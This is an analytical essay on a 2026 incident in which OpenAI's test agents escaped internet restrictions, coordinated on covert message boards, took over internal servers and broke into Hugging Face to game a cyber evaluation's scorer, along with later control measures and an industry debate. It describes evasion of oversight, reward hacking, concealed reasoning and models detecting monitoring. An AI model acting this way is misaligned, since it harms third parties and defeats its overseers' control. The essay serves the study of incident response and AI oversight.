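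The report's wording makes it hard to judge how much the responders understood. OpenAI may have taken the term "message board" from the responders' notes of 27 June, or its investigators may have added it in August. If the investigators added it, the responders may have seen only odd traffic on a server. The same doubt arose about what OpenAI's staff later said about GPT-4o.

The responders also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before. In its account, OpenAI does not mention anyone discovering this until 5 July.

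### 5 July: a broken server

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and brought a rebuilt version online within hours. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

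This was a quick and thorough response to a compromised server, but it was less suited to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or recognise the significance of the communication between agents. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on X in August that his team had not known about the agents' covert communication at that point. He added that the investigators' theory that day was "wildly different" from what OpenAI later learnt.

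The leaders appear to have understood the event as a flaw in their software, which called for a repair. The repair wiped the message board as a side effect, but it did not make the agents less willing to build another. By the early hours of 8 July agents were back on the internet, and later that day they had a new board.

OpenAI's account of these weeks changed. On 5 August two of its staff told the Black Hat security conference that the message boards had gone undetected, and Eastland reports from the talk that safety staff had shut the first one down in early July. Three weeks later, OpenAI wrote that a team had seen activity on the board in May and that nobody had set out to remove it. The speakers may not yet have known about the May observation, which would mean that OpenAI's investigators took weeks to learn what some of their colleagues had seen.

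### 17 to 20 July: from customer to attacker

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Weick's first property of sensemaking is that it depends on identity, and this is an unusually clear example. A company that sees itself as a possible victim asks what it has lost and has no obvious reason to search its own records for the attacker. Yet by 17 July, OpenAI's security staff had known for twelve days that agents had taken over one of its servers, and another team had known for seven weeks that agents could reach the internet. Someone who had both facts in mind might have asked whether OpenAI's own agents were the attackers. The question would still have seemed strange, because OpenAI describes the intrusion as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone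 without authorisation.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving credentials for Artifactory. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, as they had in June, but this time they decided to stop the runs. They began at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents gained control of more of OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys.

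On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. OpenAI told Hugging Face, and learnt that the company had already replaced two of the credentials after a break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The companies established that they were investigating the same event only by comparing their findings. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part the next day, in a post calling the event a "security incident during model evaluation".

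### What outside investigators examined

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy, to assess how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw written reasoning, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and 70,000 messages sent between them. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

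The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, writes that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They spent the following days trying to make the scorer accept answers they had not properly earned. OpenAI's technical report mostly describes agents looking for solutions online, though the company's shorter account also discusses their efforts to satisfy the scorer. Even people who had the transcripts needed time to get past the first plausible explanation, which was that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the test answers.

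The assessment covers the models' behaviour over a period that OpenAI set, not how OpenAI's staff interpreted the warnings. Forlini and Greenblatt give the period as 7 to 13 July, which excludes all three warnings. On the investigators' own page, Wijk and colleagues give it as 26 June to 13 July, which would include the June alert and the outage but not what the team saw in May. Six days would in any case have been a short time to study both the agents and the people.

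METR praised OpenAI for setting a precedent with the access it gave, and has since called for more. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents that can check how often similar behaviour occurred during training. These investigations would reveal more about how the agents learnt this behaviour. To find out why people let the tests continue, an investigator would also need on-call logs, chat messages and interviews with the team that saw the board in May.

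### Why the warnings did not stop the tests

The simplest explanation is that teams did not share information with each other. One team saw the message board in May, on-call staff traced it in June, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know it existed. This looks like the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, similarly concludes that OpenAI missed warning signs despite having evidence of suspicious behaviour.

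Poor communication is a good explanation for what happened in July, but not for what happened in June, when the on-call staff who traced the activity to the agents also advised letting the evaluation continue. Passing on their findings would have helped only if someone else had judged them more significant. People also tend to escalate what they think is important, so staff may have failed to pass information on because of how they interpreted it.

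A different explanation is that the events did not fit the company's categories. OpenAI now says that agents can behave in ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". Security staff usually look for an intruder, but on 27 June there was only a test that OpenAI was running. Alignment researchers look for models with unintended aims, but would not normally receive an alert about network traffic. Each group could reasonably have thought that the other was mostly responsible for handling the matter.

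Another episode from the same months supports this. In May and June, thousands of OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on an old German-language programming wiki, exchanging information that helped them complete evaluations and get around restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident'* (2026) reports that OpenAI knew about this but acknowledged it only in September, after others had found out. The company then said it needed standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models". Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Staff who treat misalignment as a property measure it and report the score in a system card some weeks later, whereas staff who treat it as an incident alert someone immediately, even at night. OpenAI seems to have had a well-developed routine for measuring misalignment but not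 much of one for responding to incidents.

There is reason to be wary of this explanation, because it suits OpenAI (nobody can be blamed much for failing to recognise something new) and because parts of the event were not new. Agents were using the internet without permission, which breaks a basic security rule whether a person or a program does it. The framework OpenAI published in May also listed loss of control as a category of risk. That category fit the event, but perhaps nobody connected it with a few notes on a package server.

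The remaining explanation is that OpenAI's employees had grown used to models cheating. OpenAI's technical report describes reward hacking as a long-standing problem that affects all current frontier language models, and most of the cheating OpenAI found was looking up answers on public websites or in a program's version history. "Frontier models really like to cheat," Michael Dalton of OpenAI told the Black Hat audience. An employee who saw an agent go online for a missing file in May could have classed it as another reward hack to fix when there was time.

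If OpenAI's staff dismissed the activity in May and June as ordinary cheating, that would resemble the normalisation of deviance. The evidence that they did is indirect, and OpenAI does not report anyone doing so. NASA's engineers measured each new case of O-ring damage and formally accepted it. OpenAI discovered only afterwards, by searching old transcripts, that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had increased during training, so staff could hardly have grown used to the increase. They may, however, have grown used to the label "reward hacking", which covers everything from copying an answer to breaking into a server.

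They had also overlooked a warning from ExploitGym's creators that some of the test's tasks might be impossible. After the incident, OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. An impossible task looks like a minor flaw in a test if the worst result is a low score, but a more serious one if agents keep trying for days by whatever means they can find.

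Of these explanations, the lack of a fitting category best accounts for the decision on 27 June, and poor communication for the one on 5 July. Too little is known about May to choose an explanation.

### How obvious was it at the time?

Anyone who now reads that staff saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet will find it hard to believe that nobody stopped the tests, partly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was once we know that it happened. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical episodes and told some of them how each had ended. Those who knew the ending judged it more likely than the others did, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

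Incident reports encourage hindsight bias because their authors select the events that led to the outcome. OpenAI's table of key events begins on 20 April, with the first file an agent wrote to Artifactory. Nobody had such a table in June, and the on-call staff had only one alert from an evaluation that was bound to produce suspicious activity, along with however many other alerts they were handling.

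OpenAI published two accounts on the same day that differed in how they judged the early signals. In the technical report, it wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight", some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter account, it wrote that they "should have". Press reports claimed more than OpenAI did, including The Next Web's, which was headlined *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An earlier response might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI responded on 5 July, six days before the first break-in at Hugging Face, but the agents got out again almost as soon as the tests resumed.

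It is fairer to judge the staff by what they could have known and done at the time. The ban on internet access was in place before any agent broke it, so the team that saw the violations in May did not need hindsight to recognise them. A halt in June would also have delayed some test results by only about two days, the length of the halt to cyber evaluations in early July. Both points count against the decision to carry on.

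As with the GPT-4o testers' flags, whether carrying on was justified also depends heavily on how often earlier alerts had been false alarms, and OpenAI has not published that figure. Carrying on was harder to justify if responders had never before found agents communicating across separate tests.

Some people argue that the general danger was foreseeable, even if this attack was not. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote a Fortune commentary under a headline that called the hack "just a matter of time". She may be right, but her article appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure, when the hack was easier to see as predictable. Warnings from before July would be better evidence that the danger was foreseeable.

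Hindsight can also make a company's fixes look better than they are. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That system was not running on these evaluations in July, and OpenAI says it used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. A monitor adjusted after studying an attack should detect that attack. It is unknown how well it would detect a different one, or how many false alarms it would raise.

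### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The procedure will specify which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. OpenAI's examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents in separate runs. Both had happened by the end of May, so the team that saw them would have had a clear reason to report them under the new categories.

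The most important change is that OpenAI now expects the people on call to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. People have to order the pause, although CyberScoop's *OpenAI* describes it as automatic. OpenAI's monitors now send alerts to security and research staff, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations if nobody responds to a page.

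To see what the rule changes, suppose staff receive 100 severe alerts, 5 real and 95 false. After 30 minutes, they have reached a firm conclusion about most of them.

| After 30 minutes | Real alerts | False alerts | If staff must show danger to pause | If staff must show the alert is false to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff have shown that it is real | 2 | 0 | Pause | Pause |
| Staff have shown that it is false | 0 | 76 | Continue | Continue |
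| Staff cannot tell | 3 | 19 | Continue | Pause |

The rule affects only the last row, where it stops three more real incidents but causes 19 needless pauses. That is worthwhile if letting a real incident continue does more than about six times as much harm as a needless pause, which seems likely when the agents involved are good at hacking. The rule reverses the burden of proof, as precautionary classification does, but it applies to a run in progress and people have half an hour to decide.

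If the alert at 12:03 on 19 July had paged someone, and OpenAI had classed it as severe, staff would have had to pause the evaluation by about 12:33. The theft of the 956 secrets appears in OpenAI's timeline at 14:43, more than two hours later.

The new rule might have made no difference on 27 June. The responders had no doubts when they advised against stopping, because they had traced the alert to its source. Whether tracing an alert would now count as showing it to be false depends on what "false" means. The tool had correctly detected probing of the network, and the responders seem to have concluded that the probing was harmless. If staff can clear an alert by establishing that it came from a hacking test, the new rule would let the next ExploitGym continue too. To prevent that, they would have to apply OpenAI's new list of behaviours strictly, treating coordination between separate runs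 as a real alert even when they know which test caused it.

A rule like this also depends on staff being willing to use it. If most pauses turn out to be needless, researchers who lose time on their experiments will complain, and responders may start dismissing alerts as false just before the 30-minute limit to avoid a pause. People outside OpenAI couldn't tell from a written procedure whether this was happening, but figures on how many alerts staff clear, how quickly, and how many of those they later reclassify as real would help.

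### Controls announced in November

On 9 November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which the company's *Safety* page lists as a way to track and stop AI workloads. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job gets an identity number, and every time the job asks a model for output, Control Room checks whether the job still has permission to run. When a person or a monitor withdraws permission, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused.

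The kill switch is useful because OpenAI's research jobs are scattered, and each might otherwise need its own shutdown method. But the problem in June was that staff decided they did not need to stop anything, not that the switch was slow. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also distinguishes between noticing a problem and stopping a job. It adds that OpenAI has not published figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have led to a stop.

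OpenAI now also requires every research job in which agents use models to be linked to an approved safety case, which may do more to change how staff interpret what they see. A safety case is the kind of structured argument that Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to understand. If the safety case for a hacking test includes the claim that the agents cannot communicate with one another, a message between them contradicts the argument for running the test. Responders could then compare the alert with the safety case, and "it's only the evaluation" would no longer be a sufficient reason to dismiss it.

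OpenAI described its wider controls on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, and that it concedes isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI trains its frontier models without access to the live internet. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

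This automatic stop deals directly with what the team saw in May. The job ends before anyone has to decide whether unauthorised internet access is a bug, a reward hack or an escape. Like a capability threshold, though, the rule covers only what the people who wrote it foresaw, and OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one. OpenAI will still depend on someone noticing anything unfamiliar and on colleagues taking that person seriously.

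OpenAI has explained its new controls in much more detail than its earlier decisions. In August, it said it was separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and evaluation. As of late November, it does not appear to have published the results. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the reforms address the reasons staff had for carrying on.

### Warnings that did stop work

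Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have stopped work over a warning in other cases. OpenAI had earlier paused a long-horizon model, one designed to work on a task for a long time, and Anthropic reportedly reversed three days of training in February 2026. These cases make it less likely that OpenAI let ExploitGym continue in June because it was generally unwilling to interrupt its research.

According to OpenAI's timeline, the outage on 4 July stopped the evaluations. Researchers needed the service that had failed, so someone had to deal with it, and security staff already had a routine for a compromised server. The messages seen in May revealed more about the agents' intentions, but they had not broken anything, so people could notice them, find them odd and go back to work.

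The alerts of 27 June and 19 July are more alike. Both came from security monitoring, and responders traced both to ExploitGym. Shortly before the July alert, however, responders had discovered that agents could take over a server, and the alert concerned credentials for the service they had just rebuilt. Tracing an alert to the evaluation had apparently been reassuring in June, but after that experience it was a reason for alarm.

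By September, the kind of sign that a team had noticed in May was enough to halt much of OpenAI's work. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that a model in training got limited access to the internet on 20 September, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The sign was easier to interpret after the Hugging Face intrusion, but staff had not become better at reading ambiguous signs.

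On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests, in incidents dating back to April. According to Axios, Meta also reported within weeks of the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during testing. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted both companies to search their own records, or at least to look at them differently. Before July, a tester who found signs of a break-in in a transcript could assume that the target was part of the exercise. OpenAI's disclosure showed that a test could reach a real company, which gave testers a reason to check.

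## Researchers and executives disagree in autumn 2026

After the Hugging Face intrusion, staff and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic largely agreed that more capable models could be dangerous, but they disagreed about whether to release the next models, keep them inside the company or stop training them. By the end of November 2026, politicians and investors were also following the argument.

### From the staff letter to the Axios report

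More than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which appeared in July (Curi, 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Axios). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adopted the letter's name for his own plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman agreed and said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

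After an agent got past a network filter during training on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed American government websites.

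OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, OpenAI described this on 18 November as a delay and said it had needed more time to bring the model up to its safety standards.

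On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor their models better. Two days later Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that more than two dozen sources thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for laws including speed limits on using AI to build its own successors.

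### What they think should happen

Some of Mills's sources think the companies can solve the problems in time. Amodei agrees, provided developers slow down. He argues that today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them how AI goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the risk. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think nobody could build AI safely. But he does not explain how he would discover this, as thezvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Without an answer, staff who believe it is time to stop have no agreed test to hold him to.

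Other sources want companies to stop training new models altogether. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises their two main concerns. The first is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, can encourage reward hacking and teach the model to get round its restrictions. The second is that models increasingly conceal their reasoning or give misleading explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes a researcher who told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

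A compromise would be to keep the strongest models internal, or to offer them only for selected business and scientific uses, an option that Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is hard to dispute, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. Anthropic relies heavily on models it has not released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company described a "Model 2" that its staff used for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that it had no plans to release. A company that accepts the spokesperson's point might stop using a worrying model, or might decide that it loses little safety by selling the model with good safeguards.

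Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to a delay Meta had chosen for itself. A common slowdown would add little if every company could recognise a dangerous model and hold it back, but OpenAI's failure to recognise its own agents' behaviour before July is a reason to doubt that they can. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds large models, expected research to continue at the same speed but said companies could withhold new abilities from the public. That would not reduce the risk from internal use.

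The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) oversimplifies the dispute by presenting it as one between researchers and management. Mills's sources disagree with one another, and some executives say much the same as the worried staff. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in September that models were getting better at detecting when someone was watching them. Two months later Pachocki, one of the company's leaders, wrote that he expected this trend to continue and the current methods of checking models' aims to become less reliable. The two seem to accept similar facts, and the harder disagreement is about how much progress and revenue a company should give up because of them.

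### What unnamed sources can show

Mills's sources are unnamed and the models they describe are unreleased, so outsiders cannot check most of what they say. Two dozen people are also a small part of companies that employ thousands, and alarmed employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The article is good evidence that people inside both companies are having this argument, but not of how many hold each view. The letter is better evidence of how far concern has spread, although signing a letter with a thousand colleagues takes less conviction than risking one's job.

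OpenAI has confirmed part of the claim about hidden reasoning. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), the company acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and says this was unintended. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the non-profit Nightingale, told Axios that the loss of insight into models' reasoning was "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face". Missing reasoning and misleading explanations both make monitoring harder, but neither has to come from an intent to deceive. Training that rewards convincing explanations could produce misleading ones, much as training on users' approval made GPT-4o flatter people.

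### Why the same test reassures only some people

Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about the danger if they disagree about how good the tests are. Suppose two researchers both start with a 20% probability that a new model has dangerous aims. They agree that a safe model always passes the test. One thinks the test would catch a dangerous model 80% of the time. The other thinks that a dangerous model would usually recognise the test and behave well, so the test would catch it only 10% of the time. If *d* is the chance of catching a dangerous model, the probability of danger after *n* passes is

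0.2(1 − *d*)ⁿ / [0.2(1 − *d*)ⁿ + 0.8]

| Chance that the test catches a dangerous model | Probability of danger after one pass | After three passes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 18% | 15% |

After the model passes three tests, the researcher who trusts the test considers it safe, while the sceptic has learnt very little. Each may think the other is ignoring the evidence, and more tests of the same kind will not resolve their disagreement. The calculation also overstates the evidence by treating the tests as independent, since a model that recognises one test would probably recognise the others.

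They would make more progress by measuring *d*. A company could deliberately train a model to misbehave, give it to testers who do not know what is wrong with it, and count how often they find the problem. The result would be imperfect, since misbehaviour trained on purpose may be easier to spot than misbehaviour that developed unnoticed.

### How Amodei frames the danger

Amodei wrote his essays for governments and the public as well as his staff, and inside Anthropic they serve as sensegiving. In September he presented the problem as one of speed. He defined pacing as giving safety work enough time to keep up and stated that it "does not mean halting model training". Staff who accept this can take the danger seriously and keep building models. Amodei also adopted the letter's name and said what it excluded, which gave him influence over what its signatories seemed to have asked for.

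He added that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI might deceive people. He may be right, but his argument is also retrospective in Weick's sense, since it makes both Anthropic's earlier speed and its present caution look sensible. His most useful request was for every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, because staff elsewhere could otherwise easily have dismissed the incident as a rival's blunder.

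In November Amodei argued that the size of the risk from AI depends on the choices developers make, rejecting the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If so, employees' careful work makes AI safer, which gives them a reason to stay. They also have to accept that Anthropic does more good at the front of the field. Amodei thinks a leading company has more influence in getting others to adopt good practices, though he concedes that being ahead speeds everyone up. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

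Thezvi's main objection is that careful work is enough only if it can solve the remaining problems, and Amodei mostly asserts that it can rather than arguing for it. Thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if everyone, including China, took part. That question matters to employees because it separates those who would stop if others did from those who think stopping is wrong in any case.

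Some staff had rejected the idea of a careful leader before Amodei wrote either essay. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in early September and publicly attacked Anthropic's safety practices, and several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns. Joe Benton, who had worked on one of its safety teams, wrote that he had left to hold AI companies to account. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* quotes him on colleagues who want to do the right thing but feel trapped in a race. They think less scrupulous people will take their company's place if it stops, and that they may help cause enormous harm if it continues, a dilemma that a slower race would not remove.

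### Pachocki's number

Pachocki described the danger as something that developers could measure together. He proposed that they compare their models by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. The model reads text that developers kept out of its training and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its log-perplexity is

−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ

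where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better predictions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the scores that Pachocki disclosed. The percentages below convert them into the typical probability given to the correct token (a geometric mean), assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most developers do.

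| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reports at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Not yet known |

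Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in what models can do, and Pachocki stresses that it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at what point. The main advantage of a limit on perplexity over a capability threshold is that it would also apply to abilities nobody is testing for. But nobody knows at what perplexity a model becomes too dangerous, so the first limit would be largely a guess.

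Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model gains after its initial training on text. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they are almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time, so an effective limit would depend heavily on the "other measurements" that Pachocki wants to use with it. Microsoft's AI chief objects that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

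Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Reuters noted he did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Staff who accept his proposal therefore have to accept that OpenAI can keep training until its competitors agree to stop at the same point. He also warned that AI-driven research could bring a rush of advances "as soon as 2027", which would leave little time for an agreement. Employees who think training is already too dangerous would get a number to watch without a decision to stop. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra but still had stronger models by November, as its chart of scores includes GPT-6.2 and an even better internal model.

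### What dissent has changed

Objections that staff raise inside a company are the hardest for outsiders to trace. OpenAI employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. Greg Brockman, its president, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI says its positions depend on what it sees in its technology. Curi also reports that executives were adapting to a political backlash, so staff may be claiming credit for changes that would have happened anyway.

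Curi attributes the researchers' influence to their scarcity. Companies have offered the most sought-after ones pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and cannot easily replace them. A junior evaluator has much less leverage, even one who has read the most worrying transcripts.

Employees also cannot object to plans they do not know about. Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would have stopped states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or undergo independent evaluations. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that the secrecy made it hard for staff to oppose the bill. The draft then leaked and critics attacked it, which appears to have led Anthropic to promise to rewrite the part restricting states. Amodei wrote in November that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

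Resignations have had different effects at different times. *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (Axios, 2026) reports that several people left AI companies with public warnings in February 2026. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause later that month. In September, Amodei published his first essay within days of Coxon's resignation. By then the Hugging Face attack had made such warnings harder to dismiss. Amodei did not name the resignation as one of his reasons, so we can't tell how much it influenced him.

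Talking to the press can move politicians quickly, but it is the riskiest way for employees to object. After Mills's article, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until next year to act. In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken a "deep level of trust". According to Wiblin, the three say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason in simultaneous meetings, and Wall Street Journal reporting traces the firings to a leak investigation.

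OpenAI has not said exactly what the researchers did, so outsiders cannot tell whether it punished a real breach or unwelcome opinions. A company needs to protect its secrets, some of which would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But if colleagues conclude that OpenAI fired the three for dissent, they may also say less in the internal meetings where people decide how to interpret a strange result.

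### Does the alarm serve the companies?

Sceptics suspect that frightening claims about AI benefit the firms that build it. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to convince investors that they would grow fast and governments that their risks were acceptable. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* had made a similar complaint in June. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found that interpretations of Amodei's September essay ranged from a marketing ploy to a plan that was nowhere near enough.

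One test of the suspicion is whether the companies gave up anything they would have kept if they did not believe their own warnings. The best evidence that they did is OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which competitors could not have known was unsafe. But states were already looking into the Hugging Face attack, and another escape could have been very expensive, so a company that cared only about money might also have waited. OpenAI also gave competitors a clearer view of its progress by publishing its perplexity scores, though this earned it praise from some of its critics.

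Anthropic says it moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date, but also reports that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had disclosed a delay of more than a month. The disclosure makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also means that Mills's article, published a month later, cannot have caused the delay. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

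Anthropic largely kept to its sales plans in the meantime. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares fell below their initial price on the morning of Mills's article and rose about 7% when news of the delay spread. Neither movement is much evidence of what investors think of caution, because index funds had to buy the stock on the day it rose.

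Amodei also points to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June, which he says probably lost it much of a several-month lead. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, sets Amodei's examples beside a critic's list, which includes $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Thezvi accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot through its choices but thinks other considerations forced some of them.

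These costs are too large for the alarm to be only advertising. They are consistent with a milder suspicion, that companies prefer caution that costs them little and rules that would slow everyone equally. The advertising theory also doesn't explain the employees' alarm well, because many employees hold shares that could lose value if fear delays a product, and Mills's unnamed sources gained no publicity. The danger may be real even when a warning about it suits the company that gives it.

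### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators from an outside organisation such as METR. They would have continuing access much like an employee's, with desks, badges and company laptops. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By the end of November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

Outside testers usually examine a model shortly before release or, like the METR and Redwood investigators at OpenAI, arrive after something has gone wrong. Embedded evaluators could watch training as it happens, report incidents and check whether staff follow the practices the company advertises. Anthropic has promised, for example, not to use a new frontier model to make future models more capable for 14 days after training it. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. An evaluator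 with access to the project records could check how honestly Anthropic applies that exemption, and whether pretraining really stopped until January.

Evaluators could also hear from both sides of an internal argument. A worried employee could show them a transcript without resigning or contacting a reporter, if the company's rules protected such conversations. Evaluators could also find out how often alarms are false and how often monitors miss something, figures that companies rarely publish.

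So far the access seems to fall short of the promise. Thezvi writes that the companies have let evaluators in but, to protect trade secrets, have not given them everything an employee would see. Evaluators who spend months beside a company's staff may also come to share the staff's assumptions about which oddities are normal.

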